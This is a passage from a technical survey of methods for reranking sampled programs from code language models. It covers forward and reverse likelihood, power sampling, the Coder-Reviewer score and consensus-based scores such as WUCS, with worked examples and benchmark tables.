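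Huang and colleagues tested this with seven models on six tasks in mathematics, logic and science. They drew up to 50 responses at a temperature of 1 and kept the one with the highest total log-probability. This improved on a single sample for every pairing of model and task, and on greedy decoding for some pairings. Correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every pairing they examined. None of the tasks involved writing code, so the results support the general mechanism but don't show how large the gain is for programs.

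*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) did include code. Its sampling target is the power distribution, which is formed by raising the probability of every complete text to a power α and rescaling the results to add up to one. With α = 4, a text that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows, the most probable text gets nearly all of the probability.

Low-temperature sampling has a different effect, because it sharpens each token choice separately. A token that leads to many mediocre continuations can then beat one that leads to a single very good one. To sample from the power distribution approximately, Karan and Du use this procedure:

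1. Extend the text by a block of tokens.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and write a new version from there to the end of the block.
3. Compare the probabilities of the old and new versions, each raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the sampler was to propose each one. Always accept the new version if this ratio is at least 1, and otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.
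4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times, then add the next block.

They tested two 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. They report that the sampler could do better on HumanEval than versions of the models trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method. Those versions were trained on mathematics, though, so HumanEval was outside the field they had been optimized for. The result is evidence that high-probability programs are often good ones, but it doesn't measure how much is gained by reranking ordinary samples.

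The sampler also needs a lot of computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 8.8 times as much as ordinary sampling on mathematics problems. The paper shows that a next token's weight under the power distribution is its low-temperature weight multiplied by a factor for how probable its continuations are. Its method estimates that factor from a few trial continuations, so it can generate the text in one go. The paper reports that this cuts delay more than tenfold compared with Karan and Du's method, and that accuracy on mathematics, science and code matched or beat GRPO in several settings.

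Later work found less benefit from the original sampler. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the sampler scored 13.75% with Qwen3-4B-Base on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, while greedy decoding scored 13.33%. On 90 problems from earlier years, the sampler scored 10.00% and greedy decoding scored 11.11%. The sampler's outputs ended in repetition 13.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for ordinary sampling.

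The sampler probably produces repetition because it mostly compares versions of equal length, up to the end of the current block. The sum of log-probabilities over a whole text usually favours short outputs, but when lengths are equal, it favours versions with runs of predictable tokens.

### Probability belongs to a text

A correct algorithm can be written in many ways. The programmer can call the result `total`, `result`, `out`, `acc` or `s`, and compute it with a loop or a one-line expression. Those two choices alone give ten programs with the same behaviour. A language model assigns each one a separate probability, and reranking by forward likelihood compares the probabilities of these individual texts.

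Suppose a model gives each of these ten programs a probability of 6%, so it writes a correct program 60% of the time. It gives 10% to one particular wrong program and divides the remaining 30% among many other wrong programs, each with less than 6%. The model is six times as likely to write a correct program as this wrong program, but each correct program has a log-probability of −2.81 and the wrong one has −2.30. Ranking by the sum picks the wrong program whenever it is in the pool. If all the programs have the same number of tokens, ranking by the mean does too.

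This can happen even when the model assigns all its probability to one algorithm. A choice among ten equally likely variable names lowers a program's summed log-probability by 2.3, as much as 22 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each. The name doesn't affect the program's result, but it lowers the sum nearly as much as the bug in the opening example does.

In calibration experiments by Spiess and colleagues, GPT-3.5 passed the tests on 64.6% of HumanEval problems. When they used the probability of the whole program as the model's confidence, the average gap between confidence and pass rate was 0.63, almost as large as the pass rate. The model had therefore given most of its programs, right or wrong, a probability close to zero. Much of the probability of a correct answer was presumably spread over other ways of writing it.

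Karan and Du use a small example to show how the power distribution favours a first letter that leads to one highly probable text. The possible two-letter texts are ab, with a probability of 0.40, and ba and bb, with 0.25 each. (The remaining 0.10 is unassigned, which doesn't affect the comparison.) With α = 2, ab has a weight of 0.40² = 0.160, and the other two have a combined weight of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. But if ba and bb were two wordings of the correct program and ab were wrong, the same sharpening would make the wrong behaviour more probable than the correct one, although it was less probable before sharpening.

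For tasks with a short final answer, voting avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues extracted the answer from each response and chose the most frequent one, which approximates adding up the probabilities of all the texts that lead to it. This generally produced larger gains than using the sum log-probability. Programs have no final answer to extract, but running them and grouping them by output serves a similar purpose.

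Cleaning up the programs' text can merge some variants without running them, as Entezari Maleki and colleagues did for capitalization in SQL. Programs that use different algorithms for the same task would remain separate.

### Degenerate programs

Zhang and colleagues tested both scores on sanitized MBPP, with code-davinci-002 as the model, by planting degenerate programs in the pools. One had only a `return` statement in its body. Another printed the numbers 1 to 50 with a separate `print` statement for each, one per line. A third only repeated the description in a comment, which is mainly a problem for reverse likelihood.

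They measured each planted program's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the program's rank, averaged over all tasks. First place counts as 1 and tenth place as 1/10. A good score should rank these programs low, but the summed score ranked the bare `return` high, and the mean score ranked the fifty `print` lines high.

Zhang and colleagues give the pool size as 25 programs in one sentence and 125 in another. The size matters for judging the exact values, since a program at a random position would have an expected reciprocal rank of about 0.15 in a pool of 25 and 0.04 in a pool of 125. It doesn't affect the contrast between the two scores, because both scores were used to rank the same pools.

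A test with planted programs can reveal a bias but cannot show how often the bias does harm, because that depends on how often the model writes such programs itself. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with and without the cleaning rules from the previous section. These rules drop trivial and highly repetitive programs, strip comments and messages, and, for function-completion tasks, give all the functions a standard name. The repetition test measures how much zlib, a standard compression library, shrinks a program, and its fourfold threshold catches the fifty `print` lines.

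The zlib rule works because the compressor replaces repeated text with a short reference to its earlier occurrence. The rule has little effect on short programs, which contain few repeats. It could also reject a correct program that is long and regular, such as a chain of dozens of similar conditions, so it is worth testing the threshold on the kind of code being reranked.

The next table gives the percentage of correct picks with code-davinci-002. The figures differ from those in the previous section because Zhang and colleagues had also removed programs that crashed.

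| Selection | HumanEval, without rules | HumanEval, with rules | MBPP sanitized, without rules | MBPP sanitized, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.0 | 49.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Sum | 38.1 | 45.1 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Mean | 59.7 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 60.5 |

Removing programs that crash cannot replace the rules, because a function that immediately returns nothing runs without an error. On sanitized MBPP, the rules raised the sum from 2.8 points below random selection to 1.0 above it. On HumanEval, they closed more than half of the gap but left the sum 4.1 points below random selection.

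The mean barely changed on either benchmark, so extreme repetition was probably rare in these pools. Zhang and colleagues found that the rules mattered more for the mean on NL2Bash, where repetitive commands were more common. The rules need no tests, take almost no computation and improved every selection method in this experiment, so there is little reason to omit them.

### Why a larger pool can lower accuracy

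Degenerate programs are one reason a larger pool can lower accuracy (see the previous section). The example with ten phrasings shows that accuracy can fall even when no program is degenerate.

In this case, the selector succeeds if the pool contains at least one correct program and no copy of the most probable program, which is wrong. The chance of drawing no copy of that program in n samples is 0.9ⁿ. This includes the 0.3ⁿ chance that every sample is some other wrong program, so the selector's accuracy is 0.9ⁿ − 0.3ⁿ.

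| Pool size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ranking by the sum | 60.0% | 72.0% | 70.2% | 58.8% | 34.9% | 7.2% |

As the number of samples grows, accuracy rises at first because a second sample may be correct when the first is not. It then falls because the most probable program, which is wrong, becomes almost certain to be among the samples. Random selection stays at 60% for any number of samples.

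As the pool of samples grows, ranking by summed log-probability approaches 100% accuracy on any task where the model's most probable program is correct. With an unlimited pool, it would solve all of those tasks and no others. Whether a larger pool helps on a benchmark therefore depends on the share of tasks where the most probable program is correct.

Zhang and colleagues varied the pool size up to about 50 with code-davinci-002. On HumanEval, sanitized MBPP and the plotting questions, accuracy with the sum began to fall after five or ten samples, even with the rejection rules, so programs other than the obvious degenerate ones must have contributed to the decline. Accuracy with the mean was more stable on HumanEval and MBPP, but it also fell with more samples on the plotting questions.

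Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern outside code. In most cases accuracy levelled off at around 10 or 20 samples, and in some it fell. They attribute some of the declines to models so weak on the task that their probabilities were a poor guide. In other cases, they say, ranking by the sum selected short responses that skipped the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

Ranking 100 samples by mean token log-probability still gave Codex-S a clear gain on HumanEval in 2021, so accuracy doesn't always fall as samples are added. But when programs are ranked by forward likelihood alone, drawing more samples may not improve accuracy. A user who has a few tasks with known answers can test this with little effort by drawing one large pool for each task, ranking random subsets of different sizes and seeing where accuracy peaks.

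### Familiar bugs

A model may give a bug a high probability because that bug was in its training data. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model See, Model Do?* with 16,899 pairs of Java statements, each a bug from an open-source project and its fix. They checked whether each version appeared in the Stack v2, a public collection of code used to train the models in the study. The collection contained neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%.

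They then computed the probability of each version given the code before it. The next table shows how often the fix had a higher mean log-probability, expressed as a geometric mean, than the bug.

| Version in the training data | StarCoder2-7B | Mellum-4B | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 62% | 64% | 54% |
| Only the bug | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Both | 51% | 51% | 49% |
| Neither | 57% | 57% | 56% |

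When neither version was in the training data, the models ranked the fix above the bug slightly more often than chance. This is perhaps the cleanest estimate here of how well the mean can be used to identify correct code that the model hasn't seen, and the signal is weak. When only the bug was in the training data, all three models ranked it higher in most pairs.

The figures for Mellum-4B are less certain than the others. Perplexity should rank every pair the same way the geometric mean does, but the paper lists 53% and 58% for perplexity in the first two rows instead of 64% and 47%.

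The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of exposure, because the groups contain different bugs. Bugs that appeared in the data without their fixes had survived an average of 14,152 later changes to the project, compared with 6,169 for all pairs. Such long-lived bugs may look more natural to programmers as well as to models, so the kind of bug may explain some of the difference, though exposure is still a plausible cause.

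The effect varied with the type of error. The models ranked operator fixes above the bugs regardless of which version was in their training data, but their ranking of numeric fixes depended heavily on it. When only the numeric fix was in the data, Mellum-4B ranked the fix higher in 87 pairs and the bug higher in 31. When only the bug was, it ranked the fix higher in 56 pairs and the bug higher in 102. A wrong constant often fits the surrounding code as well as the right one, so the model has little besides prior exposure to distinguish them.

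Al-Kaswan and colleagues also had the models write the missing statement, with five samples per pair at a temperature of 0.8. The samples reproduced the bug far more often than the fix in every group, and most often when only the bug was in the training data. Such a bug fills the reranker's pool with copies, and those copies also get high scores. The experiment may overstate the problem, since it uses places where a programmer had already made that mistake.

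Another of their measures compares only the least probable token in each statement and chooses the statement where that token is more probable. It picked the fix in 68% to 79% of pairs across all the models and exposure groups. This fits the idea that an error often shows up as one improbable token, which an average can hide.

However, a bug and its fix share much of their text, so the least probable token may be the same in both. The reported shares add up to 100% with no separate category for such ties, so the way the researchers counted them could affect the result. The researchers suggest using such measures to rank several completions, but their experiment compared pairs of human-written statements, and sampled candidates can differ in many more ways than a bug and its fix.

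## Scoring by the probability of the description given the program

Reverse likelihood is the probability of the task description given the program, p(x | y). A program that does the task should make the task's description easy to predict. Suppose a description ends with "to two decimal places". A model might give this phrase a probability of 0.2 after reading a program with a rounding step, but only 0.001 after reading one without. The phrase then adds log(0.2 / 0.001), or about 5.3, to the rounding program's score relative to the other's. Words such as "return the" are about equally probable after any candidate, so they have little effect on the ranking.

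Every candidate is scored on the same description, so dividing the score by the number of description tokens doesn't change the ranking, and a program's length doesn't directly affect its score. A program's wording also matters less than it does for forward likelihood. In the previous section's example, a free choice among ten variable names lowered a program's sum log-probability by 2.3, but a different variable name should hardly change how predictable the description is.

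A program with a small bug, such as `<` where it needs `<=`, makes the description almost as easy to predict as the correct program does. Reverse likelihood should therefore be better at catching candidates that do a different task or skip a requirement than at catching small bugs.

### Codex-D, a model trained to write descriptions

Chen and colleagues tried the idea in 2021 with a separate model. In Python, a function's description, or docstring, normally comes before its code, and they found it hard to get Codex to write the two in the opposite order. They therefore trained Codex-D to predict the docstring, using the same problems as Codex-S but putting the function header first, then the reference solution, then the docstring. Their motive was safety, because such a model can describe the intent behind generated code.

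No automatic test can tell whether a docstring is right, so Chen and colleagues graded ten of Codex-D's docstrings for each HumanEval problem by hand, 1,640 in all. They accepted a docstring only if it specified the code uniquely and accurately. Codex-D's docstrings passed 20.3% of the time, compared with 32.2% for Codex-S's programs at the same temperature. The most common errors were leaving out an important detail and making up a task based on the function's name. One docstring read "I just found this function online." Chen and colleagues suggest that the training docstrings may have been poor, since developers tend to spend less time on them than on code.

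"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" ranks candidates by the probability of the original docstring given each program, a method it calls back-translation. This beat random selection but did worse than ranking by mean log-probability. The paper reports that the method also seemed to overfit quickly, presumably because a larger pool holds more wrong programs with high scores, as with forward likelihood.

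Codex-D's tendency to leave out details may help explain the weak result. If a model rarely mentions a requirement even when the code meets it, it assigns the requirement's words a low probability after every candidate, so the score separates the candidates poorly.

### Getting the reverse score from a prompt

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that no separate model is necessary. They used the same model for both directions and changed only the order of the text. For the function from the first section that returns the decimal part of a number, their reverse prompt looks like this:

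```python
import math

def f(num: float):
    frac, whole = math.modf(num)
    return frac

# write a docstring for the
# above function
def f(num: float):
    """ return the decimal part
    of the input number
    """
```

The procedure for each candidate is:

1. Strip comments, docstrings and printed messages from the candidate, and give the function a standard name.
2. Place the candidate after the context, such as import lines, and before the request for a docstring.
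3. Repeat the function header and append the original description.
4. Run the model once over the whole text and add up the log-probabilities of the description's tokens. Ignore all other tokens.

The neutral name `f` probably matters because the forward prompt calls the function `get_decimal`, and a model given that name could predict much of the description without using the body. A bare `return` would then score nearly as well as the correct program. Codex-D's invented tasks show how strongly a name can influence such a model.

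For the benchmarks with three solved examples in the prompt, Zhang and colleagues put the code before the description in both the examples and the new task. Labels around each part mark it as code or description. The examples show what kind of description should follow the code, and the same layout works for SQL and shell commands.

Models trained to follow instructions need a differently worded prompt. *Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (2023) uses a hand-written prompt for two WizardCoder models and CodeGen2.5-Instruct. Cao and colleagues ask the model to recover the original instruction from the code. The score is still the probability of the user's description, so the model doesn't have to generate anything.

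Reverse likelihood therefore takes a little more compute than forward likelihood. The model can return the forward probabilities as it generates each program, but the reverse score always takes another pass per candidate. It also requires software that can return probabilities for text the user supplies, not only for tokens the model has just generated.

### The Coder-Reviewer score

Zhang and colleagues call the forward model the Coder and the reverse model the Reviewer, after the practice of having one programmer check another's code. Their Coder-Reviewer score multiplies the two probabilities, which means adding their logarithms:

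summed: log p(y | x) + log p(x | y)

normalized: log p(y | x) / |y| + log p(x | y) / |x|

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the program and |x| is the number in the description. A very low probability in either direction is enough to rank a candidate low, so the top-ranked program must have a reasonably high probability in both.

Suppose the description in the earlier example has ten tokens, and the reverse scores are −38 for A (the bare `return`), −12 for B (the correct program), and −36 for C (the repetitive program). Reranking by these scores would put B first.

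| Candidate | Forward sum | Forward mean | Reverse sum | Reverse mean | Coder-Reviewer, summed | Coder-Reviewer, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, bare return | −4.5 | −1.50 | −38 | −3.8 | −42.5 | −5.30 |
| B, correct program | −8.0 | −0.40 | −12 | −1.2 | −20.0 | −1.60 |
| C, repetitive program | −22.0 | −0.15 | −36 | −3.6 | −58.0 | −3.75 |

B came second on both forward scores but wins under both combined forms. Its leads in the invented reverse scores, 26 over A and 24 over C, are much larger than necessary. B needs a reverse lead of more than 3.5 to beat A on the summed score, and just over 0.25 per description token, or about 2.5 in total, to beat C on the normalized score.

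Dividing by length in the normalized score removes the forward sum's penalty on long programs and usually gives the description more weight. If every candidate has 100 tokens and the description has 20, the normalized score ranks the candidates as if the reverse log-probability counted five times as much as the forward one.

Li and colleagues describe a version that divides both terms by the length of the program. In the example, this gives −14.2 for A, −1.0 for B and −0.39 for C, so C, the repetitive program, ranks first. Its poor reverse score of −36 has little effect when divided by 150 program tokens. Dividing the reverse term by the length of the description avoids this, because that length is the same for every candidate.

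### The link to mutual information

The Coder-Reviewer score can also be derived as a way to penalize generic programs. The pointwise mutual information of a description x and a program y, log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], measures how much more often the two occur together than they would if they were unrelated. A bare `return` is fairly probable after any description, so it has low mutual information with all of them.

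Zhang and colleagues take a weighted version of this quantity from 2016 work on conversation models. A weight α between 0 and 1 controls how heavily the score penalizes a program for being probable in general:

log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)^α)] = log p(y | x) − α log p(y)

By Bayes' rule,

log p(y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x) − log p(x | y)

and substituting this into the right-hand side gives

(1 − α) log p(y | x) + α log p(x | y) − α log p(x)

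The last term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The remaining terms form a weighted average of the forward and reverse log-likelihoods. This average equals the forward log-likelihood at α = 0 and the reverse log-likelihood at α = 1. At α = 0.5 it is half the summed Coder-Reviewer score, which gives the same ranking.

In the example, suppose the description has a log-probability of −40 when no program precedes it. Bayes' rule then gives log p(y) as −6.5 for A, −36 for B and −26 for C. A, the bare `return`, is by far the most probable of the three without the description, and conditioning on the description raises its log-probability by only 2, compared with 28 for B. With α = 0.5, log p(y | x) − α log p(y) is −1.25 for A, 10 for B and −9 for C. Each value is 20 higher than half the candidate's Coder-Reviewer score, so the ranking is the same.

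### Why the two forms differ in practice

Zhang and colleagues also tested the form with p(y) directly. They estimated p(y) by deleting the docstring from the forward prompt and recording the probability of the function body. The next table gives the percentage of correct picks with code-davinci-002 after they removed programs that crashed.

| Score | HumanEval | MBPP sanitized |
|---|---|---|
| Coder-Reviewer, summed | 56.7 | 64.4 |
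| Form with p(y), summed | 55.3 | 63.0 |
| Coder-Reviewer, normalized | 62.5 | 61.6 |
| Form with p(y), normalized | 50.7 | 62.4 |

The largest difference is between the normalized forms on HumanEval, at 62.5% against 50.7%. The derivation from Bayes' rule applies only to the summed forms, so the normalized forms need not agree. The normalized Coder-Reviewer score divides the reverse term by the length of the description, while the form with p(y) divides it by the length of the program. Dividing by program length also makes the term α log p(x), which is the same for every candidate in the summed form, vary with program length. On sanitized MBPP, the normalized form with p(y) was slightly better.

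The summed forms are the proper test of the equality, and they differ by 1.4 points on each benchmark. The difference would be zero if the probabilities were exact and came from a single joint distribution, but the model's estimates come from separate prompts and need not be consistent with each other.

*CONTESTS* (2024), a study of consistency in language-model probabilities, gives an example with a two-word sentence in which each word is either "y" or "n". Suppose a model estimates that the second word is "y" with probability 0.9, and that the first is "y" with probability 0.9 when the second is. The probability that both are "y" is then 0.81. Suppose it also estimates that the first word is "y" with probability 0.1, and that the second is "y" with probability 0.1 when the first is. These two estimates give the same event a probability of 0.01, so no joint distribution fits all four estimates.

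An ordinary left-to-right model can't contradict itself in this way as long as it reads text in a single order. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that its next-token probabilities have exactly as many free numbers as a joint distribution, so they define one and can't conflict with it. But in Coder-Reviewer reranking, the forward prompt has the description before the program and the reverse prompt has it after, with an added instruction in between. These are two different texts, and the probabilities the model gives them can be inconsistent under Bayes' rule.

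The estimate of p(y) still depends on the task if the function's original name stays in the header after the docstring is deleted. A name like `get_decimal` reveals much of the task, so the penalty lowers the scores of programs that fit the name, many of which are correct.

Models can also break Bayes' rule when asked to state probabilities in words. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered sets of four forecasting questions whose answers should satisfy the rule. The check multiplies the answers in two pairs whose products should be equal, then takes the square root of the difference between the products. At a temperature of 0, the result exceeded 0.2 in 68.6% of the sets for GPT-3.5-turbo and 58.8% for GPT-4. These models are old, and stated forecasts are not token probabilities, so the finding is only an analogy for code reranking.

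### Why an inconsistent estimate can still help

If all the estimates were perfectly consistent, reverse likelihood would add no information to forward likelihood and p(y). But explaining code is a different skill from writing it, so the reverse prompt's errors may differ from the forward prompt's, and adding the two scores can then cancel some of them.

*Time-Reversal Provides Unsupervised Feedback to LLMs* (2024) makes a related comparison between two rewards for question answering. If the reward for an answer is its own forward log-probability, the best new model is the old one with its probabilities raised to the power 1 + α. This is the sharpening described in the previous section, which only strengthens preferences the model already has. If the reward is the log-probability of the question given the answer, the best new model instead multiplies the old probabilities by p(question |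 answer)^α, which gives the Coder-Reviewer product with an adjustable weight on the reverse part.

In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) went back to a separate reverse model. They trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to predict text from right to left. They used these models to rerank answers to mathematics problems and report gains of up to 6.6% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023, two competition sets. They also prove that the combined score penalizes faulty reasoning when it makes the question harder to reconstruct. The proof doesn't establish whether faulty reasoning usually does this, which is an empirical question.

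Yin and colleagues tested reranking with their reverse model only on mathematics, so their results don't show that such a model would be good at judging code. The 7-billion-parameter reverse model solved 1.2% of HumanEval problems, compared with 13.4% for a left-to-right model with the same design and training data. However, that test required the reverse model to write programs backwards, which is a different task from scoring a description given a program.

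### Results of the 2022 study

Zhang and colleagues compared the better of the two Coder-Reviewer scores with the better of the two forward scores for all 48 pairs of model and benchmark. Coder-Reviewer did better in 43. The largest gain was about 17 points, from 11.0% to 27.9%, for InCoder-1B on the plotting questions. Coder-Reviewer did worse by 0.2 to 2.9 points in the other five pairs, all with CodeGen models. Three of these were with the 16-billion-parameter version, on sanitized MBPP, Spider and NL2Bash.

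Those results use the executability filter. Without it, the same comparison gives 41 wins, one tie and six losses, and the largest gain is 12.9 points. Five of the six losses are again with CodeGen models, and the other is 0.3 points for code-davinci-001 on Spider. Both versions compare the better form on each side, chosen after the hidden tests have been run. A user has to choose in advance and may get less.

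The next table gives the unfiltered results on HumanEval and the plotting questions. Columns with three figures give the results for reverse likelihood alone, the summed Coder-Reviewer score and the normalized Coder-Reviewer score, in that order.

| Model | HumanEval, better forward score | HumanEval, with reverse | Plotting, better forward score | Plotting, with reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 56.5 | 53.4 / 50.6 / 57.8 | 57.1 | 60.7 / 63.0 / 64.9 |
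| code-davinci-001 | 44.2 | 42.9 / 41.6 / 49.5 | 47.8 | 53.0 / 54.2 / 53.4 |
| code-cushman | 39.7 | 36.0 / 33.9 / 39.7 | 43.2 | 47.5 / 50.3 / 49.6 |
| InCoder-6B | 18.5 | 14.7 / 21.1 / 20.1 | 20.8 | 35.5 / 33.7 / 32.8 |
| InCoder-1B | 10.5 | 8.4 / 10.6 / 10.5 | 9.6 | 22.3 / 21.6 / 21.5 |
| CodeGen-16B | 36.1 | 35.6 / 37.3 / 37.8 | 31.0 | 40.2 / 40.3 / 41.0 |
| CodeGen-6B | 29.8 | 29.9 / 31.0 / 31.3 | 21.9 | 31.0 / 25.9 / 27.7 |
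| CodeGen-2B | 26.0 | 23.3 / 27.2 / 26.1 | 23.6 | 25.7 / 25.9 / 24.5 |

On HumanEval, adding the reverse score helps only a little. The better combined form beats the better forward score by more than three points for only one model, code-davinci-001. On the plotting questions, the reverse score alone beats both forward scores for all eight models, by 2.1 to 14.7 points. For InCoder and CodeGen-6B, it also beats both combined forms.

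Zhang and colleagues don't explain why reverse likelihood does so well on plotting. One possibility is that plotting requests name visible features, such as a legend or a rotated label, and plotting code sets these features with similarly named commands. The word "legend" in a request would be much less predictable from a candidate that omits the legend.

Averages over the eight models show how the pattern changes between benchmarks. The figures are gains over random selection without the executability filter.

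| Benchmark | Better forward score on average | Reverse alone | Coder-Reviewer, summed | Coder-Reviewer, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +6.0 (mean) | +4.1 | +5.3 | +7.7 |
| MBPP sanitized | +3.7 (mean) | +1.4 | +6.3 | +4.6 |
| Plotting | +2.3 (mean) | +11.0 | +10.9 | +10.9 |
| MBPP | +3.5 (sum) | +6.0 | +7.8 | +6.5 |
| Spider | +10.9 (sum) | +3.3 | +9.9 | +6.8 |
| NL2Bash (BLEU) | −2.9 (mean) | +0.3 | +5.4 | +1.0 |

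The summed Coder-Reviewer score beats random selection in all 48 pairs, which neither forward score does. However, the normalized form is better on HumanEval, and the forward sum alone is better on Spider. The shortfall on Spider comes almost entirely from the CodeGen models, which lose 1.8 to 4.1 points when the reverse score is added. The other five models change by a point or less.

CodeGen's reverse scores were often weak. Reverse likelihood alone did worse than random selection in only four of the 48 pairs, all involving a CodeGen model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences in training made these models worse at estimating p(x | y) with this prompt.

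Two scores that each do worse than random selection can do better than it when added together. On NL2Bash, CodeGen-6B gets 33.2 BLEU with random selection, 25.2 with the forward sum and 29.4 with reverse likelihood, but 40.3 when the forward sum and reverse likelihood are added. Their biases probably offset each other, since the forward sum favours commands that are too short, while reverse likelihood may favour longer ones that share more words with the description.

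The combined score was also steadier as the pool grew. With code-davinci-002 on sanitized MBPP, additional samples reduced the accuracy of both forward and reverse likelihood, while the accuracy of the Coder-Reviewer score held up better. Results on newer open-weight models are more mixed. Cao and colleagues found Coder-Reviewer better than the forward sum in 9 of 12 settings but 8 points worse in one.

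### Why it did better than Codex-D

On HumanEval in 2022, random selection with code-davinci-002 got 44.0%, reverse likelihood by itself got 53.4% and the mean got 56.5%. Chen and colleagues had found the same order with Codex-D in 2021. The mean beat reverse likelihood for seven of the eight models tested on HumanEval in 2022.

Much of the apparent progress therefore comes from combining the two directions. Chen and colleagues compared back-translation with mean log-probability but did not report a result for the sum of the two scores. The 2022 study also covered more kinds of task. On the plotting questions and the full MBPP, reverse likelihood beat mean log-probability for every model, so a test on HumanEval alone would have understated its value.

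Other differences may have contributed, but no experiment separates their effects. Zhang and colleagues cleaned the candidates first, while the Codex paper doesn't mention doing this for back-translation. They used code-davinci-002, which they assume had 175 billion parameters, compared with 12 billion for Codex-D. They also removed the input-output examples from HumanEval's descriptions. If the examples are left in, part of the reverse score measures how well the model predicts arbitrary inputs, which has little to do with whether the program is correct.

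### Tuning the balance

The derivation does not fix α, so Zhang and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. The best value usually improved accuracy by less than a percentage point over the default of 0.5. The main exceptions were InCoder-6B on the plotting questions and CodeGen-16B on NL2Bash. Equal weights worked less well there because reverse likelihood was far better than forward likelihood for InCoder-6B and worse than a random pick for CodeGen-16B.

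These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the best α on the same tasks they used to measure the gains. They left the tuned results out of their main comparison because they had no separate validation tasks, and they recommend tuning only to users who have some. Anyone tuning α should check which term it multiplies, because it multiplies the reverse term in the paper's derivation but the forward term in its discussion of tuning.

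In *Explain-then-Translate*, Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had a model explain a program in words before translating it into another language, and used a weighted, length-normalized score of this kind to pick one of 20 explanations. Picking by score did better than picking at random in three of four tests, by 0.9 to 2.4 points, and worse in the other, by 1.3 points. They checked the two largest gains, both 2.4 points, by generating 20 programs with each chosen explanation. The gain remained for translation from Python to Java, where 85.4% of the programs were correct, compared with 83.0% for random explanations in the original test. It disappeared for Python to Racket, where 40.7% were correct, compared with 41.1%.

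### Programs that copy the description

Reverse likelihood can favor its own kind of degenerate program, one that contains the description in a comment. The model can then predict the description by copying it, whatever the code does. If each of the ten description tokens has a probability of 95%, the reverse score is about −0.5, far better than the −12 of the correct program B.

The forward score doesn't reliably prevent this, because a comment that repeats text from the prompt can be quite predictable once it has begun. B's summed Coder-Reviewer score is −20, so the copying program ranks higher unless its forward log-probability is below about −19.5.

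In Zhang and colleagues' test with planted programs, reverse likelihood ranked a program like this high. The combined scores reduced both this bias and the forward scores' bias toward empty or repetitive programs, but the researchers still recommend stripping comments, docstrings and messages before scoring.

Together, the cleaning rules made a clear difference. The next table gives the percentage of correct picks with code-davinci-002, again with crashing programs removed.

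| Selection | HumanEval, without rules | HumanEval, with rules | MBPP sanitized, without rules | MBPP sanitized, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse alone | 57.7 | 61.2 | 55.8 | 59.5 |
| Coder-Reviewer, summed | 53.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 | 64.4 |
| Coder-Reviewer, normalized | 61.5 | 62.5 | 60.8 | 61.6 |

On sanitized MBPP, where random selection got 58.1%, reverse likelihood was 2.3 points worse than random without the rules and 0.7 points better with them. The experiment applied all the rules together, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from stripping comments and how much from rejecting empty or repetitive programs.

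Even after comments are stripped, a program can still repeat the description in its variable names or in text it prints. A variable called `decimal_part_of_number` makes the description easier to predict than one called `r`, although the two programs behave identically. Renaming all variables would remove this advantage, but it would also remove useful clues about what the code is for. A shell command that merely prints "Change the owner of dir to nginx" contains no comment to strip, runs without an error and makes that description very easy to predict.

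## Comparing candidates with one another

Forward and reverse likelihood score each candidate separately. A shell command that only prints "Change the owner of dir to nginx" gets a high reverse score even if the other 24 candidates all call `chown`, the command that changes a file's owner. A selector can also use the other candidates as evidence, without running any code.

Comparing candidates with one another can also help when a model spreads the probability of a correct answer over many versions, each less probable than a single wrong program. Versions that differ only in a variable name share almost all their other tokens, so they raise each other's scores when the score rewards similarity to the rest of the pool.

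### Agreement weighted by probability

Jain, Deoras and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight reranking for language model generations*, start from a programming problem that asks for a string `s` without the characters that occur in another string `t`. In slightly shortened form, their three candidates are:

```python
return [c for c in s if c not in t]           # A
return ''.join([c for c in s])                # B
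return ''.join([c for c in s if c not in t])  # C
```

A returns a list instead of a string, B removes nothing, and C is correct. A vote on whole programs would end in a three-way tie. But two of the three return a string, two filter the characters, and only C does both.

The method assumes that the most common choice in the pool is right for each such feature. Jain and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, a candidate with the right choice on every feature has the highest average agreement with the others. If no candidate in the pool is right on every feature, the method may miss the best one.

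A selector doesn't know which features matter, so Jain and colleagues use shared tokens as a substitute. Their full score, Consensus-WUCS, also uses token probabilities, so that a match on a token the model found unlikely counts for less. WUCS stands for weighted unigram consistency score, and a unigram is a single token. For a pool of n candidates, the calculation is

w_i(t) = average probability of token t over its occurrences in candidate i, or 0 if it doesn't occur

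agreement(i, j) = (1 / |V|) · Σ_t w_i(t) · w_j(t)

score(i) = e^mean(i) · (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ_(j≠i) agreement(i, j)

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and mean(i) is the candidate's mean log-probability. The factor e^mean(i) is therefore the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Leaving it out gives plain WUCS. Setting every nonzero weight to 1 as well gives UCS, which needs no probabilities at all.

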